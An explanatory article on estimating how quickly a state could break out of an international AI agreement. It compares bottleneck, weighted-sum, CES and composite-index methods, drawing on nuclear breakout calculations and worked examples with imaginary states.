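# Bottleneck and weighted-index models for estimating how fast a state could break out of an AI agreement

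## What a national breakout estimate measures

A breakout estimate is a forecast of how long a state would need to finish something that an agreement forbids, counted from the day it decides to break the agreement. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where the count usually stops once the state has enough material for one bomb. Researchers have applied it to proposed agreements that would limit or pause the most advanced AI. In that case, breakout time runs from the state's decision until it finishes an AI model beyond the agreed limit.

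The other parties to an AI agreement want a national breakout estimate because they need to know how long they would have to notice a violation and react. Analysts start with a country's AI chips, electricity, researchers and money, then combine these quantities, which are measured in different units, into one length of time. A bottleneck model assumes that the scarcest input limits how fast the country can break out, while a weighted index lets plenty of one input make up for a lack of another. The two methods can give very different estimates from the same data.

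### The nuclear calculation

The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the usual nuclear definition of breakout time, which is how long a country would take to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets that amount at 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, the usual weapons grade, contains that much.

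Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent of this isotope, so a state has to enrich it, and Iran does so in gas centrifuges. Engineers count the effort in separative work units (SWU). Simon Henderson, in the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, used a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin to work out that each kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 170 SWU if the starting material is natural uranium. Twenty-eight kilograms therefore take a little under 5,000. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA safeguards official, used the round 5,000 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, which he wrote in 2015 as negotiators closed in on a nuclear deal. Iran then had about 9,000 working first-generation centrifuges, and the best of them did about 1 SWU a year. So:

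5,000 SWU ÷ 9,000 SWU per year ≈ 0.56 years, or between six and seven months.

The deal limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 of these machines. The same division then gives almost exactly a year, the breakout time the Obama administration claimed for the deal. The match is somewhat coincidental, because serious estimates also account for machines that break, the time it takes to reconfigure them, and any partly enriched uranium the state already holds.

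Stocks of enriched uranium can greatly shorten breakout time. Henderson's figure falls from 170 SWU per kilogram to 63 when enrichment starts from uranium at 3.67 per cent, and to below 18 when it starts from uranium at 19.75 per cent. With a large enough stock at 19.75 per cent, the same 9,000 centrifuges would need about three weeks. By June 2022 Iran had so much uranium at 60 per cent that Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, put its breakout time at zero.

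Breakout time ends when the state has the required quantity of uranium hexafluoride gas, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out. To build a weapon, the state must still turn the gas into metal, shape the core and assemble the device. Former US officials have said that these steps could take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association, and leaked reports of an Israeli assessment in 2020 put the time to a bomb at about two years. Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's estimated breakout time fell from about twelve months to between three and six months, while the US State Department still saw no work on a weapon.

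Analysts could estimate nuclear breakout by following a single input, partly because making the material for a bomb is the slow step and inspectors can measure it. *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (Defense One, 2020) calls this step "the long pole in the tent". The other reason is that when a second quantity does enter the estimate, physics determines how to convert between the two. Garwin's spreadsheet, for example, shows how much centrifuge work a tonne of partly enriched uranium saves. Nobody has a comparable spreadsheet for AI that shows how many chips a hundred good researchers are equivalent to.

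Much of the work on AI agreements still follows the nuclear approach, focusing on chips instead of centrifuges. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found reason in the nuclear record for "qualified optimism" about verification, at least where AI development uses a lot of computing power. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors account for enough of a data centre's chip-hours that the unexplained remainder is too small for a violation.

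*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out a weakness in the uranium comparison. Existing AI models help researchers build the next ones, whereas having half a bomb's worth of uranium does nothing to speed up production of the other half. The last stretch towards a dangerous model may therefore go faster than the stretch before it.

### What analysts must settle first

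A breakout estimate needs a definition of the prohibited model as its endpoint. The simplest definition uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this total "a key determinant of model capabilities". A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those from 10^22 FLOP upwards.

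Training compute links chips to time by a simple formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. If a project achieves 40 per cent of that, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, and 5,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in under six days. If the line is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, 300,000 chips need about 96 days. Estimates for the two lines measure very different things, because anyone with a modest data centre can reach the lower line, while reaching the higher one takes a very large industrial project.

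A FLOP threshold also doesn't account for improvements in training methods. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better data and algorithms would keep raising capabilities under a fixed cap on compute. The parties could instead define the prohibited model by what it can do, which is closer to what they fear, but analysts would then have to guess how much compute such a model would take.

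A breakout estimate also depends on the state's starting stock, which for AI includes more than chips. A state that may keep a strong model starts closer to breakout than one that may not. *AI breakout time* suggests, as a rough illustration, that a stricter limit on permitted models might add as much breakout time as halving the number of chips anyone may hold. Know-how also matters. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of a detailed scenario for a US–China deal, assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. It argues that algorithms would leak to a secret project under the most open version of that deal, whereas inspectors can physically guard computers.

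Some of the stock may also be hidden. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. A reader quotes the passage in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, along with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents (H100e), each with the computing capacity of one H100. The median does not account for detection. With enough power and staff to run them, that many chips would reach 10^27 FLOP in 19 days. The group's figures are guesses about a future deal, but they show how much an estimate can depend on what inspectors missed at the outset.

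Breakout time starts when a state decides to break out, which may be long before it does anything visible. Heinonen distinguished a "creep-out", in which a state slowly exceeds its limits, from a "sneak-out" through secret facilities. A state can also withdraw openly. Treaties often allow this after a notice period, and Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement. A state that uses those months to prepare needs less time after the agreement lapses, although its total breakout time is the same.

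Finally, the horizon, or how far ahead the analysts look, determines which inputs a state has time to enlarge. The four-month notice period reflects the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four months; the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is for twelve months. A state will therefore have roughly the same data centres after three months, but over three years it can build new ones and perhaps train new researchers.

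### The four inputs

Chips do the arithmetic of training, and analysts count them in H100e so that they can add up different makes and generations. The unit captures arithmetic speed better than it captures memory or the connections between chips, which a large training run also depends on.

Power is measured as the megawatts a state can deliver to the data centre, since surplus power elsewhere in the country can't run the chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so 300,000 H100s need about 400 megawatts. Some models do not treat power as a separate input. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines compute as chips, data centres and electricity together. This is reasonable for a company that has all three, but it hides the case of a state that has chips and lacks the data centres or electricity to run them.

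Researchers choose the model's design, prepare the data, run smaller experiments and fix the main training run when it goes wrong. The unit here is the number of people with frontier experience, meaning those who have worked on models near the limit of what anyone can build. This is the worst of the four units, because a headcount gives the same weight to a new recruit as to someone who knows why the last run failed, and it leaves out the AI systems that now do part of the work.

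Money contributes to training only by buying the other inputs, so analysts who count both a state's money and its chips should avoid double-counting dollars already spent on chips. There is also a delay between spending the money and having the inputs. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that an American national project could bring forward the growth of training compute by two years.

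To compare these quantities, analysts can calculate an input ratio for each one by dividing the amount the state has by the amount a reference project requires. A ratio of 1 means the state has exactly enough. The ratios have no units, but analysts can't tell from them how much of one input would make up for a shortage of another.

### Breakout time and response time

Whether a breakout time of nine months is long or short depends on how much time the other parties need. Heinonen added detection time and action time to get the breakout time that an agreement can tolerate. If Iran did not try to hide a violation, he expected inspectors to detect it within about two weeks and the IAEA's board to need another week or two for any formal step. If Iran did try to hide it, environmental samples would take at least two months and a second round at least one more, which would leave three or four months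 to act.

Gan sets out the same comparison for a pause between two AI powers. The leader keeps its lead if

detection delay + time to restart < the rival's catch-up time,

provided the pause would otherwise last longer than that. Catch-up time here is a breakout time whose finishing line is the leader's frozen level of capability. In Gan's example the rival starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both sides keep adding computing capacity during the pause. After a year of compliance the rival needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a violation is good enough on the first day and too slow a year later. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of any real country, but the direction is hard to dispute if compute keeps growing.

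*AI breakout time* recommends aiming for a breakout time of two to three years, mainly because its author wants the true value to be at least one year and doubts that anyone can estimate it well. Underestimating a rival's breakout time is also a problem, because it may lead parties to demand restrictions or inspections they do not need. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) ties the stability of an agreement to how large a lead a defector can build, so a wrong estimate can mislead the parties about whether the agreement will hold.

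The project described earlier needs 300,000 H100e for about three months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Suppose a state has 30,000 H100e, a tenth of what the project requires, but twice the required researchers and enough power and money. If the project has to run as designed, the extra researchers don't help, and training alone takes more than two and a half years. If they can find a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, training takes three months. How close the state is to breakout therefore depends on whether its researchers can make up for the missing compute.

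## The two rules and the formulas between them

The state with 30,000 H100e has input ratios of 0.1 for chips and 2 for researchers. Economists have several formulas for combining such ratios into one number.

Three imaginary states are enough to show how far the formulas disagree. The reference project takes 12 months if it has exactly the chips, power, researchers and money it requires, and the states have these input ratios:

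| State | Chips | Power | Researchers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

State A has half of everything it needs. State B has more power, researchers and money than it needs but only a tenth of the chips. State C has only a fifth of the researchers it needs but enough of everything else.

Each formula turns a row of the table into one number, the state's output, which here means its speed relative to the reference project. Then:

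breakout time = 12 months ÷ output

This assumes that the project takes a fixed amount of work, so that working at half the speed takes twice as long. None of the formulas covers the possibility that a state with a fifth of the researchers never finishes because nobody there can solve some essential problem.

### The bottleneck rule

output = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, x₃/a₃, x₄/a₄)

Each fraction is an input ratio, the amount the state has (x) divided by the amount the project requires (a), and the output equals the smallest ratio. The usual classroom example is a car, which needs four tyres and one steering wheel. A factory with 40 tyres and seven steering wheels can make seven cars, and the other twelve tyres are useless until more steering wheels arrive.

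Economists call this the Leontief model after Wassily Leontief, who used fixed requirements of this kind to describe whole economies. According to *Des coefficients de fabrication de Walras aux coefficients techniques de Leontief* (Akhabbar and Lallement, 2011), Leontief took the idea in the early 1930s from an earlier economist, Léon Walras. *Mathematics in Economics* (Leontief, 1954) defines the coefficient a as the number of units of one industry's product that another industry uses to make each unit of its own output.

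Leontief started with the goods an economy was to deliver and calculated how much each industry would have to produce. An analyst estimating breakout works in the opposite direction, starting with the inputs a state has and calculating how fast it can go. Each input on its own would support a certain speed, and the project can't go faster than the lowest of these, which is why the estimate uses the minimum.

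The rule gives outputs of 0.5 for state A, 0.2 for state C and 0.1 for state B. Their breakout times are 24, 60 and 120 months, respectively.

Leontief called his linear functions, which assume that producers use inputs in fixed proportions, a first approximation. In *Some Basic Problems of Empirical Input-Output Analysis* (1955), he said he made this assumption out of "practical necessity, rather than theoretical convenience", because economists knew too little about how proportions vary. Econlib, an economics reference site, gives the standard objection that producers change their proportions when one input becomes more expensive.

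Analysts of AI breakout are in much the same position as Leontief was. The bottleneck rule needs only a list of what one project requires, which they can compile from a past project. It doesn't need weights or an estimate of how well researchers can replace chips. Its drawback is that it always gives the longest breakout time of any formula in this family, because it uses the smallest element and an average can't be lower than that.

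### The weighted sum

output = w₁x₁/a₁ + w₂x₂/a₂ + w₃x₃/a₃ + w₄x₄/a₄

The weights w add up to 1. With four equal weights of 0.25, state B has an output of (0.1 + 2 + 1.5 + 1.2) ÷ 4 = 1.2 and a breakout time of 10 months, so it would finish before the reference project despite having a tenth as many chips. State C has an output of 1.05 and needs 11.4 months, and state A still needs 24 months.

Caperna's training slides for the European Commission, *Aggregation methods*, describe the arithmetic mean as the most common way to combine indicators. They also explain that it lets a surplus in one component fully offset a shortfall in another, at a constant rate set by the weights.

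People who choose weights often think of them as degrees of importance, so it helps to work out the rate in physical units. Suppose the reference project requires 300,000 H100e and 500 researchers. Equal weights then mean that one researcher is worth 600 chips. This applies to the 5,000th researcher as well as the 501st, even in a state that has no chips. An analyst should use equal weights only if they would defend that figure.

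### The function that contains both

Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow (1961), in *Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency*, brought a more general formula into wide use, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, credits them with introducing it to economics. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, wrote more cautiously that they "first popularized" it. Writing r for each input ratio x/a, the function is:

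output = (w₁r₁^ρ + w₂r₂^ρ + w₃r₃^ρ + w₄r₄^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose a state gives up a few chips and adds just enough researchers to keep its output the same. The number of researchers it adds per chip given up is the replacement rate, which rises as chips become scarcer relative to researchers. σ is the percentage change in the ratio of researchers to chips that goes with a 1 per cent change in the replacement rate. If σ is high, the state can change this ratio a lot before the replacement rate rises much.

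With equal weights and both inputs measured as ratios, the replacement rate is:

researchers needed per unit of chips lost = (researcher ratio ÷ chip ratio)^(1/σ)

State B's researcher ratio is 15 times its chip ratio. If σ is infinite, the replacement rate is 1, as in the weighted sum. If σ is 1, the rate is 15, so B needs an extra 0.15 in its researcher ratio to make up for a loss of 0.01 in its chip ratio. If σ is 0.5, the rate is 15 squared, or 225, and as σ approaches zero, the rate grows without limit.

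Particular values of σ turn the CES function into more familiar formulas. When σ is infinite, ρ is 1, so the exponents disappear and leave the weighted sum.

When σ is 1, ρ is 0, and the formula as written fails because it contains 1/ρ. It does have a limit, though. For a very small ρ, r^ρ is close to 1 + ρ ln r. The weighted average of these terms is 1 plus ρ times the average logarithm, and raising that to the power 1/ρ gives, in the limit, the exponential of the average logarithm. This is the weighted geometric mean, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function:

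output = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × r₃^w₃ × r₄^w₄

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the function becomes the weighted harmonic mean:

output = 1 ÷ (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂ + w₃/r₃ + w₄/r₄)

As σ falls towards zero, ρ falls towards minus infinity and the output approaches the smallest ratio. At a σ of 1/6, for example, ρ is −5. State B's chip ratio of 0.1 raised to that power is 100,000, while its other three terms total less than 1. The output is 0.13, already close to the minimum of 0.1.

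The four formulas give these results for the three states, with breakout times in months in brackets:

| Formula | σ | A | B | C | Fastest to slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0.50 (24) | 0.10 (120) | 0.20 (60) | A, C, B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 0.50 (24) | 0.33 (36) | 0.55 (22) | C, A, B |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.50 (24) | 0.77 (15.5) | 0.82 (14.7) | C, B, A |
| Arithmetic mean | infinite | 0.50 (24) | 1.20 (10) | 1.05 (11.4) | B, C, A |

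No two formulas rank the three states in the same order. State A's output is 0.5 under every formula because its ratio is the same for every input. The formulas differ only on B and C, whose ratios vary from input to input. For B, the longest estimate of breakout time is twelve times the shortest.

The order also changes within a narrow range of σ, with C overtaking A at about 0.45, B overtaking A at about 0.66, and B overtaking C at about 1.2. An analyst who knew only that σ was between 0.4 and 1.3 could therefore defend any of the four orders. Actual estimates are even further apart. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for research compute and labour at AI companies as 2.58 in one version of its model and roughly zero in another.

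All of this depends on entering each input as a ratio to its requirement. If an analyst enters raw quantities, the result changes with the units, because counting chips in thousands instead of single chips has the same effect as changing their weight. Economists have a related difficulty with capital and labour. *The normalized CES production function*, by Klump, McAdam and Willman, surveys "normalization" as a promising way to resolve many of the uncertainties that had discouraged economists from using values of σ other than 1. Using ratios has a similar purpose here. It makes every formula give an output of 1 for the reference project, so analysts can change σ without also changing their starting point.

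### What a missing input costs and what a surplus adds

The formulas differ most when a state has none of an input. Under the minimum, a state with no chips has an output of zero and never finishes. The geometric mean also gives zero, because one of its factors is zero, and the harmonic mean falls to zero as the chip ratio does. When σ is above 1, the formula lets a state finish without chips. If B lost all its chips, its output under the arithmetic mean would fall only from 1.2 to 1.175, and it would still train a frontier model in 10.2 months. Even with a σ of 2, which is far from perfect substitution, its breakout time would be 13.8 months.

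Changes in B's inputs show how much each formula credits to a surplus. In the table below, B either acquires still more power, equal to the reference project's whole requirement, or doubles its small stock of chips:

| State B's breakout time in months | Minimum | Harmonic | Geometric | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 120 | 36 | 15.5 | 10 |
| Power ratio rises from 2 to 3 | 120 | 35.5 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
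| Chip ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 60 | 21 | 13.0 | 9.8 |

The extra power saves no time under the minimum and two weeks under the harmonic mean. Under the arithmetic mean it saves 1.7 months, although B can't even use the power it already has, while doubling B's chips saves less than a week. An inspector who relied on that result would watch B's power stations and pay little attention to its chip imports.

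Caperna illustrates the same effect with a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. Adding a point to either water or sanitation raises the arithmetic mean by about 5 per cent. The geometric mean rises by about 4 per cent if the point goes to water and by about 20 per cent if it goes to sanitation. If the country gains a point for water and loses one for sanitation, the arithmetic mean does not change, but the geometric mean falls by almost a third.

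Below a σ of 1 there is also a ceiling on what surpluses can achieve. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary study of economic growth, model production as a set of tasks with a σ below 1. An infinite amount of one task then still leaves total output finite, because the other tasks hold it back, and they call such tasks "weak links". With four equally weighted inputs, the ceiling is easy to calculate:

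highest possible output = scarcest ratio × 4^(σ/(1 − σ))

At a σ of 0.5 the multiplier is 4. Even with unlimited power, researchers and money, State B's output would stay below 0.4, so a breakout would take at least 30 months. At a σ of 0.9 the multiplier is 4 to the ninth power, or about 262,000, so the ceiling no longer matters in practice. The bottleneck model is therefore a good approximation only if σ is far below 1, and showing that chips and researchers are complements establishes only that σ is below 1.

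### Several elasticities and several recipes

A CES function with a single σ assumes that every pair of inputs is equally easy to substitute. This is hard to believe for a training project, because chips do nothing without electricity, while a better research team might need somewhat less computing.

Analysts can avoid this by combining the inputs in steps, with a different σ at each step. Economists call the result a nested CES function. Jones and Tonetti's model has a similar structure, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task but the tasks are complements.

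Suppose an analyst first takes the minimum of chips and power, calls it hardware, and then takes the geometric mean of hardware and researchers. This leaves out money, for reasons given below. State B has 0.1 for hardware and 1.5 for researchers, which gives an output of 0.39 and a breakout time of 31 months. C has 1 and 0.2, and needs 27 months. A still needs 24. The order is now A, C, B, the same as under the plain minimum, even though hardware and researchers still have a σ of 1. B had looked fast under the ordinary geometric mean partly because its spare power made up for its shortage of chips.

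Conversely, a state can have some freedom to substitute even when each individual project has fixed requirements. Say B's researchers know a second recipe for the prohibited model, one that requires a tenth of the chips, twice the researchers, and no more power or money than the first. Under this recipe, B's chip ratio is 1 and its researcher ratio is 0.75. The bottleneck rule then gives 16 months, down from 120 under the first recipe, although neither recipe allows any substitution.

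Leontief similarly suspected that when proportions in an industry seemed to vary, statisticians had often added together dissimilar processes, each with fixed proportions. With enough processes, the total can look very smooth. The encyclopedia article *Fixed Coefficients Production Function* explains that an industry of fixed-proportion firms behaves like a Cobb–Douglas function if capacity across the firms follows a Pareto distribution.

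In a breakout, the state's σ depends on which other recipes its researchers know or could find before the deadline. Evidence from a single training run therefore can't settle it, even if the engineers are right that their run could not have gone ahead with fewer chips. σ may well be higher over three years than over three months.

### Scores are not input ratios

Many analysts start from scores between 0 and 100 instead of input ratios, often because the scores already exist. They can easily mistake the lowest score for the result of a bottleneck model. In *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, Barr (2026) applies formulas of this type to businesses. He rates how susceptible each industry is to AI with a weighted geometric mean of scores, then uses a CES function with a σ of 1/6 so that a company's weakest enabling condition limits its estimated gains. (Barr writes ρ as 5 where the formula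 above has −5; both sign conventions are common.) He says that some inputs are his own ratings and that their reliability between raters is not yet established.

A low σ produces a bottleneck in the arithmetic, but the result describes a real bottleneck only if the numbers measure each input against what the project requires. Scores usually measure inputs against the leading country instead.

Take the project that requires 300,000 H100e and 500 researchers. The leading country has 3 million H100e and 600 researchers, and a rival has 300,000 H100e and 250 researchers. The rival's input ratios are 1 for chips and 0.5 for researchers, so researchers are its bottleneck. Scored as a percentage of the leader, the rival gets 10 for chips and 42 for researchers, which wrongly suggests that chips are the bottleneck. An agreement that concentrated on the rival's chips because of these scores would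 target the wrong input.

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to breakout. If the leader doubles its chips, the rival's chip score falls from 10 to 5, even though the rival can still train the prohibited model just as fast.

Another common method, min–max scaling, gives 100 to the highest country and 0 to the lowest and spaces the rest between them:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

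Some country therefore always scores 0, even if it has twice what the project requires. Under the minimum or the geometric mean, that country's output would be zero and it would never break out. The other scores are distorted too, because subtracting the lowest value changes the ratios between countries. A country that scores 40 does not have twice the chips of a country that scores 20.

The remedy is to divide the physical quantities behind the scores by the amounts the project requires. Some indexes include components with no physical quantity, such as expert ratings of talent. For these, someone has to judge what rating the project requires before the minimum is meaningful.

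### Stages in series and in parallel

Analysts can also estimate breakout time by adding up how long each stage of a project takes. This is very different from adding inputs, as the weighted index does, even though both methods use a sum and a fast stage can seem to make up for a slow one.

Suppose the 12-month reference project consists of four stages of three months, one after another, and that each depends on a single input. The state first buys equipment, which depends on money. It then connects the power, its researchers develop the training method, and finally its chips do the training. If half the input means twice the time, state B needs:

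3/1.2 + 3/2 + 3/1.5 + 3/0.1 = 2.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 30 = 36 months

This matches B's result under the harmonic mean because adding the times of successive stages, each of which depends on one input, always gives a weighted harmonic mean, with each input weighted by its stage's share of the reference time. The calculation therefore has a σ of 0.5, which makes the inputs complements. A month that B saves on research offsets a month's delay in training, but its researchers cannot substitute for chips. Even if B finished the other three stages instantly, it would still need 30 months.

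If the stages run in parallel, the longest one sets the breakout time. If all four activities start on the first day and each takes 12 months in the reference project, B needs 10 months for money, 6 for power, 8 for research and 120 for chips, so it finishes after 120 months. This is the bottleneck model again, because taking the longest time is equivalent to taking the lowest speed.

Most real projects combine the two arrangements. A state might spend nine months building a data centre while its researchers spend six months on the training method, and then train for three months:

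max(9, 6) + 3 = 12 months

With twice as many researchers, the state would finish the method in three months, but the project would not finish any sooner because it would still be waiting for the building. With half as many, the method would take 12 months and the whole project 15. Engineers use the term "critical path" for the chain of stages that determines the finishing date. An input off the critical path can become the binding one if it gets scarce enough.

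Stage times have a practical advantage over an abstract σ because people who have built data centres can say how long it took. The weak point is the assumption that each stage depends on only one input. Researchers, for example, also have to fix training runs that go wrong, so a shortage of them would slow training as well as research.

### Money and what it buys

The A, B and C example lists money as an input because many analysts include it, but money should not be treated like the other inputs, since it only buys them. Leontief describes a firm's cost as a function of the inputs it uses. Whitfill and Wu do the same for AI research. Their CES function contains research compute and labour, and money enters only through wages and the rental price of chips, as a cost that companies try to keep down.

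In a weighted sum, counting both a state's chips and the money it already spent on them makes rich states look faster than they are. With money included, State C has an output of 1.05 and needs 11.4 months. Without money, and with equal weights for the other three inputs, its output is 0.9 and it needs 13.3 months. If its high money ratio mostly reflects the chips it already owns, 13.3 months is the better estimate.

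The bottleneck rule can produce the opposite error. A state that has spent all its money on the chips, power connections and researchers the project requires has three ratios of 1 and a money ratio of 0. Because the rule takes the minimum, it gives an output of zero, even though the state is ready to start.

One way to avoid both errors is to count only unspent money, as the inputs it can buy before the deadline. Suppose B's unspent money would raise its chip ratio from 0.1 to 0.6, with delivery after six months. Under the bottleneck rule, B works at a tenth of the reference speed for those six months and completes 0.6 months' worth of work. The remaining 11.4 months' worth, at a speed of 0.6, takes 19 months. B's breakout time is therefore 25 months, compared with 120 if it never buys anything. If the chips take a year to arrive, it is 30 months, and if an export ban stops the delivery,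 it is 120 months again.

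## How weighted indices of national capability are built

Several organisations already rank countries using composite indices, which combine many measurements into one score for each country, so analysts who want a weighted index of AI capability don't have to build one. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, surveyed nine of the main publications, seven of which produce an overall score. None of the seven formulas he describes lets the lowest component determine the score. An analyst who uses one of these scores therefore accepts the assumption that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another.

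### Indicators, scales and weights

Building an index starts with choosing indicators, the quantities it will measure. A breakout estimate has four inputs, but published indices measure something broader and use many more. Stanford University's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) has 42 indicators, including the capacity of a country's supercomputers but also its internet speed, mentions of AI in its parliament and social media posts about AI.

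Many indicators measure the output of earlier AI work, such as papers, patents and finished models. These outputs also reflect the people who produced them, so an index that includes both researchers and their papers partly counts the same people twice.

Other indicators measure quantities per head or relative to the size of the economy. These are useful for comparing how far societies have taken up AI, but less suited to estimating breakout, because a training run depends on the total number of chips. The Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media created, combines absolute measures ("scale") with relative ones ("intensity"). Singapore came third in the 2025 edition, and a summary of the results by the company Comland, *Global AI Index 2025*, cites its intensity as one reason.

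The makers then put all the indicators on a common scale, for example by min–max scaling, described above. They sometimes take logarithms first, because a few countries score far higher than the rest on some indicators. NIPFP, a research institute under India's finance ministry, took logarithms of patents and investment in an index with three components. It then standardised the components to give them a comparable spread, and took a simple average.

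Taking logarithms makes a large difference to a chip score. Suppose the leading country has 3 million H100e and the lowest has 300. A state with 30,000 H100e, a tenth of what the reference project requires, scores 1 out of 100 under ordinary min–max scaling. Taking logarithms first makes each tenfold increase add 25 points, so the same state scores 50. A sum of logarithms ranks countries as a geometric mean of the raw quantities would, so an index can look like a weighted sum even though physical inputs don't replace each other at a constant rate.

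The next step is to choose the weights. Stanford consulted a panel of experts for its default weights and lets users change them. The IMF instead weights the four dimensions of its AI Preparedness Index equally, and each dimension is an average of smaller indicators.

Equal weights at every level do not give every indicator an equal weight, however. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, averages indicators into dimensions, dimensions into three pillars, and pillars into its Government AI Readiness Index. Supercomputers are one of five indicators in one of three dimensions of one pillar, so their share of the total is:

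1/5 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/45, or 2.2 per cent

A national AI strategy is the only indicator in its dimension, which is one of four in a pillar that carries a third of the index's weight. Its share of the total score is therefore 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, almost four times the share for having supercomputers. That may be reasonable for an index of how ready governments are to use AI in public services, but it would be strange for a breakout estimate.

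### A weight is a rate of exchange

As in any weighted sum, the weights set a constant rate of exchange, which in an index applies to points:

points of B needed to offset one lost point of A = weight of A ÷ weight of B

An analyst can convert this rate into physical units, but the result depends on the scale as well as the weights. The leading country in the earlier example has 3 million H100e and 600 researchers. If the lowest country has none of either, one point under ordinary min–max scaling corresponds to 30,000 H100e or six researchers. With equal weights, one researcher therefore makes up for 5,000 H100e.

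If the leader then doubles its chips, one point on the chip scale becomes 60,000 H100e. In every country's score, one researcher then makes up for a shortfall of 10,000 H100e, even though the weights haven't changed.

### Compensability and the Human Development Index

Compensability is the extent to which a high score in one part of an index makes up for a low score in another. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) made the best-known attempt to reduce it in 2010, when it replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean in its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per head. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that UNDP made the change because the old formula treated the three components as perfect substitutes.

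New York University's Development Research Institute (DRI) objected in *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010) that the new Human Development Index (HDI) formula made Africa look worse. UNDP replied in DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* that critics should judge a method by its principles and not by which countries it favours. DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) then held the data constant and changed only the formula. Countries with low scores still fell considerably, and a disproportionate number of them were in sub-Saharan Africa.

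For the same gaps between scores, the geometric mean falls further below the arithmetic mean when the scores are low, because the ratios between them are larger. A country that scores 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.3 for education and 0.2 for income has an arithmetic mean of 0.33 and a geometric mean of 0.31, about 7 per cent lower. A country that scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 has the same gaps, but its geometric mean is only 1 per cent lower than its arithmetic mean.

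The economist Martin Ravallion pointed out a more serious problem in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. The new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. When two components have equal weights, the rate at which a geometric mean exchanges one for the other is the ratio of their scores, as it was for State B's chips and researchers.

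The poor country above therefore needs only 0.4 of an income point (0.2 ÷ 0.5) to offset one lost point of life expectancy. A rich country that scores 0.9 for income and 0.95 for life expectancy needs about 0.95 of a point. Under the old formula, both needed a full point. Income also enters the index as a logarithm, so each income point takes fewer dollars in a poor country. A poor country's government could let life expectancy fall and make up the loss in its score with modest economic growth.

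Ravallion's objection is partly moral, since many people would reject the idea that a year of life counts for less in a poor country. That part does not apply to chips, because an extra chip probably should count for more in a state that has few chips and many researchers. But his objection also shows that switching to a geometric mean does not remove the rates of exchange. It makes them differ from country to country, and most users of the index won't notice them.

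*Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, which defends the new formula, found that the alternative formulas mostly rank countries alike. NIPFP got a similar result with its small AI index, where a different statistical method for setting the weights produced scores that had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals. Analysts should expect this when countries that do well on one component also tend to do well on the others. These results are less reassuring for a state with plenty of researchers and almost no chips, because the formulas disagree most about such uneven cases.

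In some ranking methods, a high score on one indicator cannot compensate for a low score on another. Caperna describes one that compares countries in pairs. For each pair, the analyst adds up the weights of the indicators on which the first country is ahead, and that country wins if the total exceeds a half. Each country's final score is its wins minus its defeats. Caperna notes that weights represent an indicator's importance only in methods like this.

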